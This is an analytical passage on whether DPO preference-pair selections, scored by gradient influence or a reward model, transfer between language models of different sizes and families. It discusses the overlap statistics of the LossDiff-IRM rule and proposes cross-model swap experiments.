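The gradient directions are a separate problem. Two models of different sizes have different parameters, so their gradients can't be compared directly. What has to carry over is the dot products between examples within each model. An SFT score needs one such product for each validation example, but a DPO score needs four. Let $K(a, b)$ be the dot product of the log-probability gradients of responses $a$ and $b$. For a training pair $(y_w, y_l)$ and a validation pair $(z_w, z_l)$, the score is proportional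 to

$$K(z_w, y_w) - K(z_w, y_l) - K(z_l, y_w) + K(z_l, y_l).$$

If the four products are 10.0, 9.6, 9.5 and 9.4 in the proxy, the result is 0.3. If the first product is 9.6 in the final model and the others are unchanged, the result is −0.1, so a 4% difference in one product turns a helpful pair into a harmful one. Real differences between models may affect all four products similarly and partly cancel, but the subtraction makes DPO scores more sensitive to such differences when the two responses are alike.

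Whether a selection transfers may also depend on model capacity. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that overly difficult preference pairs exceed a model's capacity and hinder its training. If so, a small proxy model would tend to reject hard pairs that a larger model could learn from. Rejections of mislabeled pairs should transfer better, since a pair with swapped labels is likely to harm most models.

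### Agreement between models trained with DPO

Zhang and colleagues compared the pairs that LossDiff-IRM selected for their five models and found more overlap within the Pythia family than between families. They take this as evidence that the value of a preference pair depends on the model.

Because the rule keeps more than half the pool, two unrelated selections would have an expected overlap coefficient, by chance, of 0.56 for the two smallest Pythia models and 0.64 for every other combination. An overlap of 0.70 between Llama and Qwen would therefore be only a sixth of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

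The Pythia models share a training recipe as well as a family. Zhang and colleagues trained all their weights with a learning rate of 0.0000005, but used LoRA with a rate of 0.0002 for Llama and Qwen. Some of the extra overlap could come from this shared recipe. Random variation also lowers overlap, so the natural baseline is the overlap between two runs of the same model with different seeds.

### Can a pair help one model and harm another?

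In their conference slides, Zhang and colleagues make a stronger claim, presented as "our view", that a pair that benefits one model may harm another. This is plausible given how the DPO gradient works, but overlap between LossDiff-IRM selections can't test it. The rule keeps the middle of each ranking, so it would select the same pairs for two models with exactly opposite rankings. Both selections would exclude the pairs that matter most for this claim, those ranked near the top for one model and near the bottom for the other.

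Their other evidence is that the GPT-4 score filter helped some models but not Qwen3-8B. Under DPO, Qwen did worse with that filter than with random pairs on two of three benchmarks, but the only large drop was on the small Vicuna-Bench. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same model with SLiC, the filter beat random selection on all three benchmarks, including by 10 points on Vicuna-Bench. So the apparent harm is more likely noise, or specific to one loss, than a fixed mismatch between Qwen and those pairs.

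The reward-model filter is evidence that much of a pair's value is shared between models. It selected pairs for all five models using one set of scores from a 1.4B reward model. Those selections beat random subsets in all 30 comparisons across models, benchmarks and the two training losses. With DPO on UltraFeedback, the margin was 2.7 to 7.9 points. A small model can therefore choose useful DPO pairs for a larger one, at least when it scores them as a reward model. LossDiff-IRM usually did better, but it uses a different selection rule as well as each model's own scores, so the gap doesn't measure the benefit of using each model's own scores alone.

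None of these studies tests whether gradient-based selections transfer between models under DPO. The largest final model had 13 billion parameters in the SFT experiments and 8 billion in the DPO experiments. In the DPO experiments, LossDiff-IRM always scored pairs with the model that would be trained on them, and Zhang and colleagues do not report training one model on pairs selected for another. The studies also do not directly test whether a small model's DPO gradients can select pairs for a larger model, whether such selections transfer between model families, or whether an IPROX proxy preserves influence under the DPO loss.

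A swap between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B would be a good start, because each model's selection contains 64% of the same pool. Each model would train on the other's selection, and its results would fall between those from its own selection and those from a random subset. To test whether pairs can help one model and harm another, a developer could collect the pairs that score in the top tenth for Llama and the bottom tenth for Qwen, then train both models on them. If the two models' scores were unrelated, about 490 of the 48,908 pairs would meet both conditions.
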